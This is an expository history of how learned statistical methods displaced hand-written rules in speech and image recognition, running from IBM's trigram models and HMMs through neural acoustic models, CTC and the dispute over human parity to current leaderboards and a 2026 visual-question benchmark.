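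About five rounds are usually enough. The result depends on the first guess, because the procedure can settle on numbers that are not the best possible, even though no small change would improve them. With this procedure, people only have to type out what the speakers said. They don't have to mark where each sound begins and ends, as they had done in the recordings that trained Hearsay-II's syllable rules. This made it feasible to use hours of speech where the earlier projects had used minutes.

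### Predicting the next word

IBM's first task was to recognize sentences from the New Raleigh language, an artificial grammar with a vocabulary of 250 words. At each point in a sentence, every word the grammar allowed was equally likely. This produced sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Since IBM's researchers had written the grammar, they knew the exact probability of each word sequence, P(W).

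For real English they did not. Jelinek writes that the group expected the answer to have something to do with grammar, and that one of its linguists, Stan Petrick, told them not to worry because he would "just make a little grammar". He never did. At the suggestion of John Cocke, a computer designer at IBM, the group instead predicted each word from the two before it. This is a *trigram* model, and it belongs to the family of *n-gram* models, which use sequences of n words. The obvious estimate comes from counting:

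P("ships" | "the two") = count of "the two ships" / count of "the two"

Most possible triples never appear in the training text, since a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion of them. If "ships to Guam" is missing, the estimate for that triple is zero, and so is the probability of any sentence containing it. The zero is in effect a rule that bans the phrase, so the recogniser must get it wrong however clearly the officer speaks.

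*Smoothing* moves some probability to sequences that the text lacks. IBM at first mixed the trigram estimate with estimates from word pairs and single words. Say that "ships to" occurs 50 times and "Guam" never follows it, that "Guam" follows 0.2 percent of all instances of "to", and that it makes up 0.01 percent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the smoothed probability is

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00061

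which is small but no longer zero. The weights have to come from text that was not part of the count, since on the counted text the trigrams would always look best.

The trigram model does not represent subjects or verbs, and it predicts each word from only the two before it. Jelinek's group kept trying to improve on it. Adding the parts of speech of the preceding words did not help, and decision-tree methods helped too little to justify the complication. Better smoothing and more text did help. By 1989 IBM was estimating its trigrams from about 250 million words, according to *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Schwartz, Barry and colleagues at BBN, 1989).

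### Perplexity and the quarrel over branching factor

IBM also needed to say how hard a task was. Its measure, *perplexity*, starts from the probability P that the language model gives to a text of M words:

perplexity = P^(−1/M)

If the model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, then their product P is 1/1000 and the perplexity is 10. On average, predicting a word is as hard as choosing among ten equally likely words.

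The ARPA groups had reported the average branching factor instead, which Jelinek calls a "false measure". For example, if a grammar alternates between points where only one word is possible and points where 100 words are equally likely, the average branching factor is 50.5. But the recogniser can't go wrong at half of the points, and the perplexity is 10. Branching factor also ignores that some permitted words are much likelier than others. It made the ARPA tasks look harder than they were, by differing amounts, which is another reason to distrust comparisons between the 1976 finalists.

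Jelinek puts the perplexity of New Raleigh at about 7 and that of the ARPA grammar at 2, which would mean that IBM's problem was the harder one. The figure of 2 is doubtful because he attributes it to Resource Management, a 1980s task for which BBN's most restrictive grammar had a perplexity of 10.

Perplexity is also a limited measure, as Jelinek acknowledges, because it ignores how words sound. Ten equally likely words have a perplexity of 10 whether they are the digits or rhyming letters such as B, D and E, but the letters are much easier to confuse.

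### What IBM's recognisers achieved

Bahl and others at IBM reported in 1979 that several versions of the company's recogniser had made few errors on New Raleigh sentences in July and August 1978, and that one had made none. With the grammar switched off, so that any of the 250 words could follow any other, that version got 8.8 percent of words and 53 percent of sentences wrong. The two rates are consistent, because an eight-word sentence has about a 52 percent chance of containing an error if each word has an 8.8 percent chance of being wrong.

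The zero result was therefore due in large part to a hand-written grammar, and an unusually favourable one, since the same grammar had generated the test sentences. The speakers also read the sentences in a soundproof room. The 8.8 percent result is a better measure of the learned acoustic model, because the model had no help from word order.

Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's own business correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. To make this possible, the group gave up continuous speech and required users to pause after every word and train the system to their own voice. The dictation system, Tangora, ran in roughly real time by 1984, as the group had promised its managers. It was named after Albert Tangora, who typed 147 words a minute for an hour in 1923.

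A later version ran on a personal computer, had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and needed about 20 minutes of speech from each new user. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition System*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues compared expert knowledge of pronunciation with a learned substitute for this version. The expert method spelled each word as a series of phones. The learned method used "fenones", 200 very short units of sound that a program found by grouping acoustic measurements, and derived each word's series of fenones from recordings of people saying the word. Eight new speakers read 50 sentences, and both methods used the same trigram model. The average word error was 3.5 percent with phones and 2.5 percent with fenones.

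Few comparisons from the period come so close to isolating the source of the knowledge. But the fenone models were also much more detailed, with a unit for roughly every hundredth of a second, and Bahl and colleagues think this detail explains the gain. They did not compare fenones with phone models that take neighbouring sounds into account, though they expected such models to do better than plain phones. Fenone models also required someone to record every word in the vocabulary, whereas a dictionary entry requires only a phonetic spelling.

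### Rules and statistics on Resource Management

In the 1980s DARPA funded both approaches at once. Its new programme, begun in 1984, centred on Resource Management, a collection of read sentences about naval ships with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The goal was to recognise continuous speech from people whose voices were new to the system. Carnegie Mellon's main entry, ANGEL, relied on knowledge engineering, or writing down what experts know. Kai-Fu Lee, then a doctoral student there, recalls in the interview *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026) that the inspiration was Victor Zue of MIT, who could read a sentence off a spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies in speech over time. The reasoning was that a program with the right rules could do the same.

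DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop, describes the Carnegie Mellon system. One module labelled stretches of sound with their likely phones. Another looked for words that could match the labels, using a dictionary to which more than 150 rules had added alternative pronunciations. One of these rules added a pronunciation of "Columbia" with the "i" reduced to a quick "y". Other rules penalised implausible matches, such as a "b" that lasted longer than 30 milliseconds. A further module checked whether neighbouring words could join up, and a parser assembled the sentence.

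On a 324-word task about electronic mail, the word matcher ranked the correct word first 32 percent of the time and in its top ten 76 percent of the time. When human spectrogram readers labelled the phones instead of the program, these figures rose to 60 and 93 percent. Automatic labelling was evidently a serious weakness, but even with expert labels the matcher ranked a wrong word first 40 percent of the time. The matcher was given the position of each word and had no help from grammar, so these figures are not word error rates.

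ANGEL also used some statistics. On a 708-word task about shipping, its first-choice score rose from 32 to 42 percent when its builders added a table of how likely the program was to confuse each phone label with others. They also tried parsers that used trigrams of word classes. With good input from the word matcher, the more restrictive trigram parsers did at least as well as a hand-built network of permitted sequences.

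Lee had learned about HMMs from Peter Brown, a fellow student who worked with Jelinek's group, and asked his supervisor, Raj Reddy, for permission to try them on the DARPA task. By Lee's account, Reddy answered, "I don't agree with you but I will support you". Lee trained the resulting system, SPHINX, on 40 sentences from each of 105 speakers and tested it on 150 sentences from 15 speakers, according to LDC's *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)*. BBN, which had built HWIM in the 1970s, had also changed to HMMs, and Kubala, Chow and colleagues reported results for its BYBLOS system on the DARPA 1000-word task in 1988. Huang, Alleva and colleagues reported results for an improved SPHINX in 1990.

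| System | Training | Grammar | Word error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYBLOS, 1988 | 28 minutes from each user | Sentence patterns | 1.4% |
| SPHINX, Lee's thesis | Other speakers | Word-pair probabilities | about 4% |
| SPHINX, 1990 | Other speakers | Permitted word pairs | 4.3% |
| SPHINX, 1990 | Other speakers | None | 19.9% |

These scores do not show that BYBLOS was better than SPHINX. BYBLOS was tested on the same voices it was trained on, and *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* gives a rule of thumb that a recogniser for unfamiliar voices makes about four times as many errors as one trained on its test speakers, given the same amount of training speech. BBN also based its grammar on the patterns used to build the test sentences. The two results for the 1990 version of SPHINX differ only in whether it used a grammar, and it made more than four times as many errors without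 one.

ANGEL is missing from the table because no published test appears to have compared it with an HMM recogniser on the same Resource Management sentences under the same conditions. The closest available comparison is Lee's recollection that the expert systems started at 10 or 20 percent word accuracy on the task and reached perhaps 50 or 60 percent. He recalls that his own basic HMM system got 70 or 80 percent, and that improvements then brought it to 96 percent.

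The evidence for this gap, which would be hard to explain away if accurate, is Lee's memory after nearly 40 years, and he was on the winning side. He does not say which grammar the expert systems used, and the choice of grammar alone could account for a big difference. He also gets some details wrong. He remembers running his experiments on about 20 SPARCstations, but Sun Microsystems introduced those computers only in 1989, two years after Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated SPHINX.

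Later events support him on the outcome, if not on the numbers. In *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon*, Reddy lists both approaches but gives results for only one, calling SPHINX the first system to recognise continuous speech accurately with a large vocabulary and any speaker. Within a few years, the number of laboratories using HMMs grew from a handful to dozens.

Lee's story also suggests a reason. The same recordings were available to both teams, and he ran his training on computer time that the expert-system builders left idle, since a person who writes rules from spectrograms works no faster on a faster machine. A training algorithm could turn extra recordings and computing into better estimates.

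### The linguistics that stayed

HMM recognisers relied partly on human knowledge of speech. Apart from experiments like IBM's fenones, they represented words as phones, and people wrote the pronunciation dictionaries. Their initial sound measurements drew on knowledge of the ear, which distinguishes low frequencies more finely than high ones. Lee says that SPHINX changed significantly when it switched to such a representation, which came from Shikano, a visiting Japanese researcher.

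The most valuable idea borrowed from phonetics was that a phone changes with its neighbours. The "a" in "bat" is not quite the "a" in "cat", because the tongue and lips start from different positions. Jelinek's group therefore replaced the single model of each phone with one for each combination of left and right neighbours. In "table", the vowel becomes "the vowel between T and B". An alphabet of 50 phones would give 125,000 of these *triphones*, too many to estimate, so a program grouped similar contexts together. How much context mattered in each case was estimated from recordings. Context-dependent models cut word errors roughly in half in DARPA's tests.

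Rules for pronunciation variation could make recognition worse. BBN's researchers had written rules that gave each word about two alternative pronunciations, much as ANGEL's rules did. To their surprise, recognition was best with only one pronunciation per word. Schwartz and colleagues explain that the context-dependent models already captured most of the variation, and could represent it by degrees, while a rule could only replace one phone with another. Each added pronunciation also made a word easier to confuse with other words. They add that SPHINX improved dramatically when its builders followed BBN's advice and removed all the alternative pronunciations.

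BBN's experience with grammar was similar. A grammar made from some of the Resource Management sentence patterns accepted none of the patterns the researchers had held back. After they generalised it with a semi-automatic tool, it accepted 65 percent of them, but its perplexity rose from 10 to 75. It covered only about 75 percent of new sentences that people recorded at a naval laboratory using the same vocabulary. A recogniser with this grammar could not have got the other quarter right. A statistical grammar doesn't have this problem because it rules nothing out.

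A statistical language model needs text to train on, but a new application might have only 1,000 example sentences. BBN had people supply some of what the data lacked. They put all ship names in one class, so that a training sentence about one ship counted as evidence about every ship, and they treated a whole date as a single unit. This is a hybrid in the sense used here, and counts from 1,000 sentences probably could not have replaced what people supplied.

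The best-known remark in the history of the subject is attributed to Jelinek: the recogniser's performance went up every time he fired a linguist. The wording varies from one telling to another. But in his own later account of the IBM years, management had lent the group three linguists, Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson, who eventually went back to their original department. The group also remained interested in grammar. Jelinek writes that its members were "sure" that a grammatical approach would beat trigrams, and in 1987 they paid the University of Lancaster to mark the structure of a large number of English sentences so that a program could learn from them. They wanted intelligent native speakers rather than linguists to do the marking, and expected the mistakes to cancel out. The remark is therefore misleading as a summary of IBM's work, because the group went on using the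 categories that linguists had devised even after it stopped asking linguists to write the rules.

### Telephone conversations

Word error on the DARPA tasks fell by a factor of five in five years. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* credits better acoustic and language models, shared recordings, and computers fast enough to finish a large experiment overnight. It also reports mixed results from adding training speech. On Resource Management, four times as much training speech halved the errors, possibly because the test sentences followed the same patterns as the training sentences. On the more varied sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, doubling the training speech made no significant difference.

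Ordinary telephone conversation was even harder. The line carries only part of the sound, and callers use any words they like, hesitate and correct themselves. In NIST's 2002 evaluation, the best system still got 23.9 percent of the words wrong. A 2011 abstract, reproduced on SciSpace, gives 27.4 percent for a carefully trained HMM recogniser on another set of calls. The recordings and system designs differed, so the higher figure doesn't mean recognisers had got worse. But almost 40 years after IBM wrote down the formula, a strong HMM system could still get about one word in four wrong on telephone calls.

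## Neural networks in speech and image recognition

In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) at Microsoft added a neural network to the HMM recogniser that got 27.4 percent of words wrong on telephone calls. The network replaced only the part that scores sounds, and the states, dictionary and language model stayed the same. Word error fell to 18.5 percent, a reduction of about a third. Over the next few years, neural networks replaced most of the rest of the recogniser. In image recognition, they replaced measurements that researchers had spent decades designing.

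### A new way to score sounds

IBM's early recognisers used a table of output probabilities to score how well a brief slice of sound fitted each HMM state. Later ones used *Gaussian mixtures*, sums of bell-shaped curves that describe which measurements a state tends to produce. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes Microsoft's baseline, with 39 measurements per slice, 9,304 states and 40 curves for each state.

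The network took in a slice and the five slices on each side of it. The numbers for these slices passed through seven *hidden layers*, the layers between input and output, with 2,048 units in each. A network with several hidden layers is called a *deep* network. The network then output a probability for each of the 9,304 states.

The network's output is P(state | sound), but the HMM needs P(sound | state). By Bayes' theorem, dividing the output by the state's frequency in the training data gives a number proportional to P(sound | state). Suppose the network gives a slice a probability of 0.6 for "oo" and 0.3 for "t". If "oo" makes up 2 percent of all training slices and "t" makes up 0.5 percent, the scores are 0.6 / 0.02 = 30 and 0.3 / 0.005 = 60, so the sound is better evidence for "t". The search for the best sentence is unchanged.

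To train the network, the Microsoft group needed the correct state for every slice, and nobody had marked these. They used the old Gaussian recogniser, which computed the most probable state for each slice from the recording and its transcript. The network then learned to reproduce these labels.

Hinton and colleagues list the word error at each stage of the change, on the same set of calls:

| Sound scorer | Hours of training speech | Word error |
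|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer, one slice | 309 | 29.4% |
| The same, with ten neighbouring slices | 309 | 25.7% |
| Network, seven hidden layers | 309 | 19.6% |
| The same, with an improved alignment | 309 | 18.6% |
| The same, with two-thirds of the connections removed | 309 | 18.5% |
| Gaussian mixtures, adapted to each speaker, several passes | 2,000 | 18.6% |

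The simplest network did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Most of the gain came from depth rather than size, since the seven-layer network and the one-layer network with neighbouring slices both had 45.1 million adjustable numbers. The seven-layer network also went through *pretraining*, in which each layer first learned to model the sound without labels, but this improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. The last row shows that Gaussian mixtures could reach the same accuracy with nearly seven times as much speech and much more engineering.

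A one-third reduction in error was at the high end. Deep networks had the lower error rate on all five large-vocabulary tasks that Hinton and colleagues review, but the error fell only from 18.8 to 17.5 percent on broadcast news and from 52.3 to 47.6 percent on YouTube videos. Researchers from four groups that had built such systems wrote the review, so they had some interest in the outcome, but later results support their findings.

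Deep networks also made some hand-designed processing of speech less useful. For example, short vocal tracts resonate at higher frequencies than long ones, so engineers had rescaled the frequencies for each speaker. This helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learned an equivalent correction. On TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences with every phone (speech sound) marked, one deep network got 22.4 percent of phones wrong using the customary compressed measurements. Another got 20.7 percent wrong using the less processed energy in each frequency band. The second network had two more layers, so the change of input may not account for the whole difference.

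People still supplied the phones, the pronunciation dictionary and the three-part model of each phone. The statistical language model also stayed.

### Training from sound to letters

Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) showed in *Connectionist Temporal Classification* how to train a network on recordings and transcripts without knowing which slice of a recording goes with which label. This method, usually called CTC, made it possible to drop the HMM's alignment of sounds with states.

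For every slice, a CTC network gives a probability to each label and to one extra label, the *blank*, which stands for no output. A path picks one label per slice. To turn a path into text, the program merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks, so "t, t, o" and "t, blank, o" both become "to". Suppose a recording of "to" has three slices, with these invented probabilities:

| Slice | "t" | "o" | Blank |
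|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Five paths produce "to":

| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| t, o, o | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.210 |
| t, blank, o | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.126 |
| t, o, blank | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105 |
| t, t, o | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.084 |
| blank, t, o | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 |

The path probabilities add up to 0.549, the network's probability for the transcript "to". Training adjusts the connections to raise this total for the correct transcript, whichever path contributes most. For longer recordings, the program calculates the total with a version of the HMM's forward-backward algorithm.

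The blank makes it possible to represent silences and double letters. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* begins with a simpler scheme that only merges repeats, so six slices of "cat" might be labeled "c, c, a, a, a, t". That scheme has to assign a letter to every silence and can never produce a double letter. With the blank, "t, o, o" still gives "to", but "t, o, blank, o" gives "too".

On TIMIT, Graves and colleagues found that CTC beat both an HMM and an HMM combined with the same kind of network. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber, 2008) later reported an error of 24.6 percent with a single network, about the same as the best published results, which combined several classifiers. Both networks produced phonemes, the sound categories of phonetics, so getting words would still have required a dictionary.

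*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) described a network, built at the Chinese company Baidu, that recognized speech without a pronunciation dictionary. For each slice of audio, the network chose among the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and the blank. It got 16.0 percent of words wrong on NIST's 2000 test of telephone calls, the best published result on the full test at the time.

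The network had to learn English spelling from recordings, and it spelled unfamiliar words by ear. It wrote "bostin" for "Boston", and "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game". A language model trained on 220 million phrases corrected these errors. The program looked for the letters with the highest value of

log P(letters | sound) + α log P(words) + β × (number of words)

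The first term comes from the network and the second from the language model, and the builders chose α and β by trying values on spare recordings. Unlike IBM's noisy-channel formula, which it resembles, this formula doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem, because the network already estimates the probability of the text given the sound. Common words therefore partly get credit twice, and α has to be tuned to allow for that. The search was still a beam search.

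| Part of the recogniser | HMM with Gaussian mixtures | Seide and colleagues | Deep Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound measurements | Designed | Designed | Spectrogram |
| Sound scoring | Learned curves | Learned network | Learned network |
| Units | Phones in context | Phones in context | Letters |
| Pronunciations | Written dictionary | Written dictionary | None |
| Word sequences | Counts from text | Counts from text | Counts from text |

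Some of the engineers' knowledge moved from the program into the training data. Hannun and colleagues wanted a recogniser that worked in noise, so they mixed noise into clean recordings. They used many short noise clips because a network might memorise ten hours of repeated noise and learn to subtract it. They also knew that people speak differently in loud places, so they played noise through headphones to the people they recorded. On Baidu's own noisy test set, Deep Speech got 19.1 percent of words wrong, while the best commercial system got 30.5 percent wrong. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) applied the same approach to both English and Mandarin.

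### The dispute over human parity

The best-known claim about speech recognition in this period concerned recognisers that still contained HMMs. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reported a word error rate of 8.0 percent on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. A strong recogniser in 1995 had an error rate of 43 percent on the same collection. The paper put human error at about 4 percent. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong, Droppo and colleagues traced the 4 percent figure to a "personal communication" without supporting data, and measured human error themselves.

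Microsoft compared its speech recognition system with human transcribers on the NIST test from 2000. The test had two parts, one from Switchboard and one from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft added the test recordings, without comment, to one of the batches it already sent every week to a commercial transcription company. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the transcribers on both parts, though the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

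IBM doubted the figures for human transcribers and hired another company, Appen, to repeat the measurement. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful procedure. Three people selected for their past work each transcribed everything, listening three or four times, and a fourth person checked the results.

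| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription company | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM used its best transcriber, whose error rates were 5.1 and 6.8 percent, as the human standard and concluded that machines had not reached parity. In a reply titled *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) pointed out that IBM had chosen this person by their score on the test itself. They also asked how much human effort the standard should allow, since using more transcribers or letting them confer would lower the error rate further. Microsoft had wanted to measure ordinary professional work.

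The objection about picking the best transcriber has some merit for Switchboard, where the error rate of IBM's machine falls within the range of its three transcribers' checked work. It has none for CallHome, where even the worst of the three, before any checking, made fewer errors than either machine. The gap between IBM's and Microsoft's transcribers is better explained by what they could hear. Microsoft's received short segments from one side of the call, as its recogniser did, whereas IBM's could listen to the whole conversation. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more small words, dropping "I" 73 times on CallHome, compared with 20 times for IBM's best transcriber.

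Saon and colleagues raised a second problem, which was that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test also appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their system. It got 5.9 percent of words wrong for the familiar speakers and 7.5 percent for the four new ones, but the human transcribers, who had trained on neither group, got 6.0 and 7.7 percent wrong. The four new speakers were apparently harder to understand. Four people are a small sample, but the gap between the groups was about the same for the system as for the humans, so the overlap is unlikely to have decided the result.

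*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) then reported a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. Machines had therefore matched careful professionals on conversations between strangers, but on calls between friends they had matched only transcribers who worked quickly and without context.

The errors were similar in kind, too. Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of faulty transcripts, one by a person and one by the machine. The visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53 percent, which is not reliably better than guessing. The clearest difference was that the machine wrote "uh-huh" for a hesitation such as "uh" 45 times on CallHome, while the people did so 5 times. People rarely confuse the two because speakers use "uh" to ask the other person to wait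 and "uh-huh" to encourage them to go on. IBM's recogniser also still confused the officer's homophones, writing "to" for "two" eight times and "to" for "too" seven times on CallHome.

The systems in this dispute relied much more on hand-designed components than Deep Speech did. Both scored thousands of context-dependent HMM states. Microsoft's system made its first pass with a language model based on word counts, then used neural language models to re-rank the 500 best sentences. It also needed to combine several acoustic models, because the best one alone got 6.4 percent of words wrong on Switchboard. Removing human knowledge had simplified speech recognition by 2017 but had not yet produced the lowest error rates.

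### Speech recognition in 2026

Learned systems without a pronunciation dictionary now lead in speech recognition. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues maintain a public ranking, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), that covered 86 recognisers on 27 March 2026. Cohere Labs Transcribe had the lowest average word error rate, 5.42 percent, on English clips of up to 30 seconds from meetings, audiobooks, business calls, talks and parliamentary speeches. On longer recordings, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 had the lowest average, 7.32 percent.

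The most accurate systems have two parts. An *encoder* turns the sound into lists of numbers, and a *decoder* writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the text already written. In six of the top ten, the decoder is a large language model already trained on written text. CTC is still used where speed matters. The best CTC system has an error rate of 7.40 percent but transcribes 2,730 seconds of audio per second, about five times as fast as the most accurate system.

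Scoring still uses hand-written rules. Before counting errors, a program strips punctuation, standardises spelling, changes "zero" to "0" and deletes filler words. Dropping every "um" therefore does not count as an error, which makes these scores hard to compare with the Switchboard results.

Some recognisers cover a very large number of languages, with some loss of accuracy in English. Meta's Omnilingual ASR handles 1,676 languages and gets 8.14 percent of words wrong on the English clips, which puts it 53rd. When NVIDIA extended its Canary model from 4 languages to 25, English errors rose from 6.50 to 7.15 percent. Accuracy also varies between the languages a model covers. When Meta released Omnilingual in November 2025, it reported that fewer than 10 percent of characters were wrong in 78 percent of the languages, so the rest had character error rates of at least 10 percent. A single wrong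 character makes the whole word wrong, so word error rates in those languages are probably much higher.

Averages also hide differences between speakers of one language. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The gap remained when both groups said the same phrases, which suggests that it came from how the systems scored sounds rather than from vocabulary or grammar. The recordings of Black speakers came from CORAAL, a collection that the leaderboard now includes among its longer recordings. The 2020 figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current systems.

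Decoders that write fluent text sometimes invent speech, an error that older recognisers seldom made. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, on thousands of recordings and found that about 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences nobody had said. These were more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with the language disorder aphasia often do. The decoder can continue the text plausibly even when there is no speech. Word error rate is a poor measure of this problem because it counts an invented sentence about violence the same as an equal number of misheard small words.

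### Vision from hand-written models

Image recognition went through a similar change, and the two fields borrowed from each other. Microsoft's and IBM's speech networks of 2016 and 2017 both included designs first made for images. But image recognition began with more logic-based methods than speech recognition did. In *Machine Perception of Three-Dimensional Solids* (1963), Lawrence Roberts, a doctoral student at MIT, described a program that used geometry to identify blocks in a photograph.

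The program first compared the brightness of neighbouring points and marked where the brightness changed sharply. It joined these marks into straight lines and looked for closed shapes, such as triangles and four-sided figures. Then it tried to explain the shapes as views of three solids stored in its memory: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch, turn and combine these solids. To work out how far away a block was, it assumed that every block rested on the ground or on another block. If it succeeded, it could draw the scene from a different side.

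Roberts had written down all the program's information about objects, and this worked for simple scenes of blocks. The method could not handle much else, because a cup has no straight edges and a coat has no fixed shape to store. Even with blocks, shadows and surface marks produced lines where no edge existed, and no line was visible between two faces of equal brightness.

Later work on blocks often avoided this problem by starting from clean line drawings. David Waltz's program of the early 1970s, also from MIT, used drawings prepared by a person. It labelled each line as an outward edge, an inward edge, a shadow and so on. Only some combinations of labels are physically possible where lines meet, so the program crossed out impossible labels until, in many drawings, one interpretation was left. This method is close to pure deduction and works very well on a perfect drawing. If a line is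 missing, though, the program may cross out the correct labels. The logic-based speech program in the example about the two ships had the same weakness when the microphone missed "the".

### Designed features and ImageNet

By the 2000s most researchers designed *features*, measurements that should stay roughly the same when the lighting or position changes, instead of writing complete descriptions of objects. A program then learned from examples how to weigh the features. *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) used this method to find pedestrians. The program divided a window of 64 by 128 pixels into small squares and recorded, for each square, how strongly the brightness changed in each of nine directions. After adjusting for local contrast, it had 3,780 numbers per window. A classifier multiplied each number by a learned weight and added the results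 to decide whether the window contained a person.

For this program, Dalal and Triggs decided that edge directions matter more than colour or absolute brightness, and chose how finely to measure those directions. The classifier could not recover any information these choices discarded. The program did not, however, contain a rule stating that people have legs.

The ImageNet competition of 2012 was the decisive test of designed features. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and had to label new ones. A program could give five answers per photograph, and made an error if none was right. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports an error rate of 15.3 percent for the winning network. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on designed features, had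 an error rate of 26.2 percent.

The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on additional ImageNet pictures. Without those two, the error was 16.4 percent, so the extra pictures account for only about one point of a gap of nearly eleven. This is an unusually clean comparison of learned and designed features because the entrants had the same labelled photographs and a common test, though their computing power differed. The network trained for five to six days on two graphics processors, and its builders expected faster processors and more data to improve it further.

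Their network took in pixels, with only the average brightness removed. Its first layers were *convolutional*, meaning that they applied small filters at regular steps across the picture, with each filter using the same connection strengths everywhere. In the first layer, each filter covered 11 by 11 pixels and had 363 adjustable numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. A unit connected to the whole picture would need about 150,000. After training, many of these filters responded to edges in particular directions. The network had learned the kind of edge detection that Dalal and Triggs had designed by hand, along with colour filters, which they had left out.

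The network's builders no longer had to decide what to measure, but they still supplied human knowledge in other ways. They used convolution, which assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. They also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph, so that it learned that these changes don't affect what an object is. Like Baidu's noise recordings, the copies supplied human knowledge as data. The list of categories came from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that people had written.

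### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, removed most of the assumptions about images that are built into convolution. Their *vision transformer* cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes a sequence of words. In each layer, every patch can draw on information from every other patch, in proportions that depend on their contents. The network has to learn during training that neighbouring patches are usually related. It even has to learn how the patches are arranged, since each position is initially represented by a list of random numbers.

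The accuracy of vision transformers depends on the amount of training data. When trained only on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, they were a few points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. When both kinds were trained first on Google's private collection of about 300 million pictures, the best vision transformer labelled 88.55 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly on the first guess, compared with 87.54 percent for a large convolutional network. Another convolutional network, trained by a different method, reached about 88.5 percent. The assumptions built into convolution substituted for training examples, so they helped most when examples were scarce.

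Less structure isn't always better. Among the open speech recognisers that Srivastav and colleagues rank, the most common encoders are based on the Conformer, a transformer with convolution added back, and most of the top-ranked systems use one. The vision transformer still relied on the division of images into patches, the choice of training pictures and the labels.

### Simple pictures that defeat leading models

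General-purpose models now answer questions about pictures as well as text, but interpreting images is one of their weaker skills. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a group of coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

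The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and required a model to get all four right on four tries each. By this measure the top five averaged 85.8 percent. If errors were random, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all sixteen tries right only 61 percent of the time. The higher actual score means that errors cluster on particular questions.

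Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the 18 models. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). One of the tested models assigned these causes, but a second model from another company put the visual share at 72 percent. The share partly reflects the choice of questions, so it does not estimate how often models misread pictures in ordinary use. About 58 percent of the questions came with a picture, and the makers kept only questions and variants that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly.

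Two other results suggest that the weakness is real. On the candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision, at 84 percent, whereas vision was the models' worst category. Extra reasoning also helped little with vision. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only 3.1 points on vision. More reasoning probably can't make up for details that the model failed to extract from the picture.

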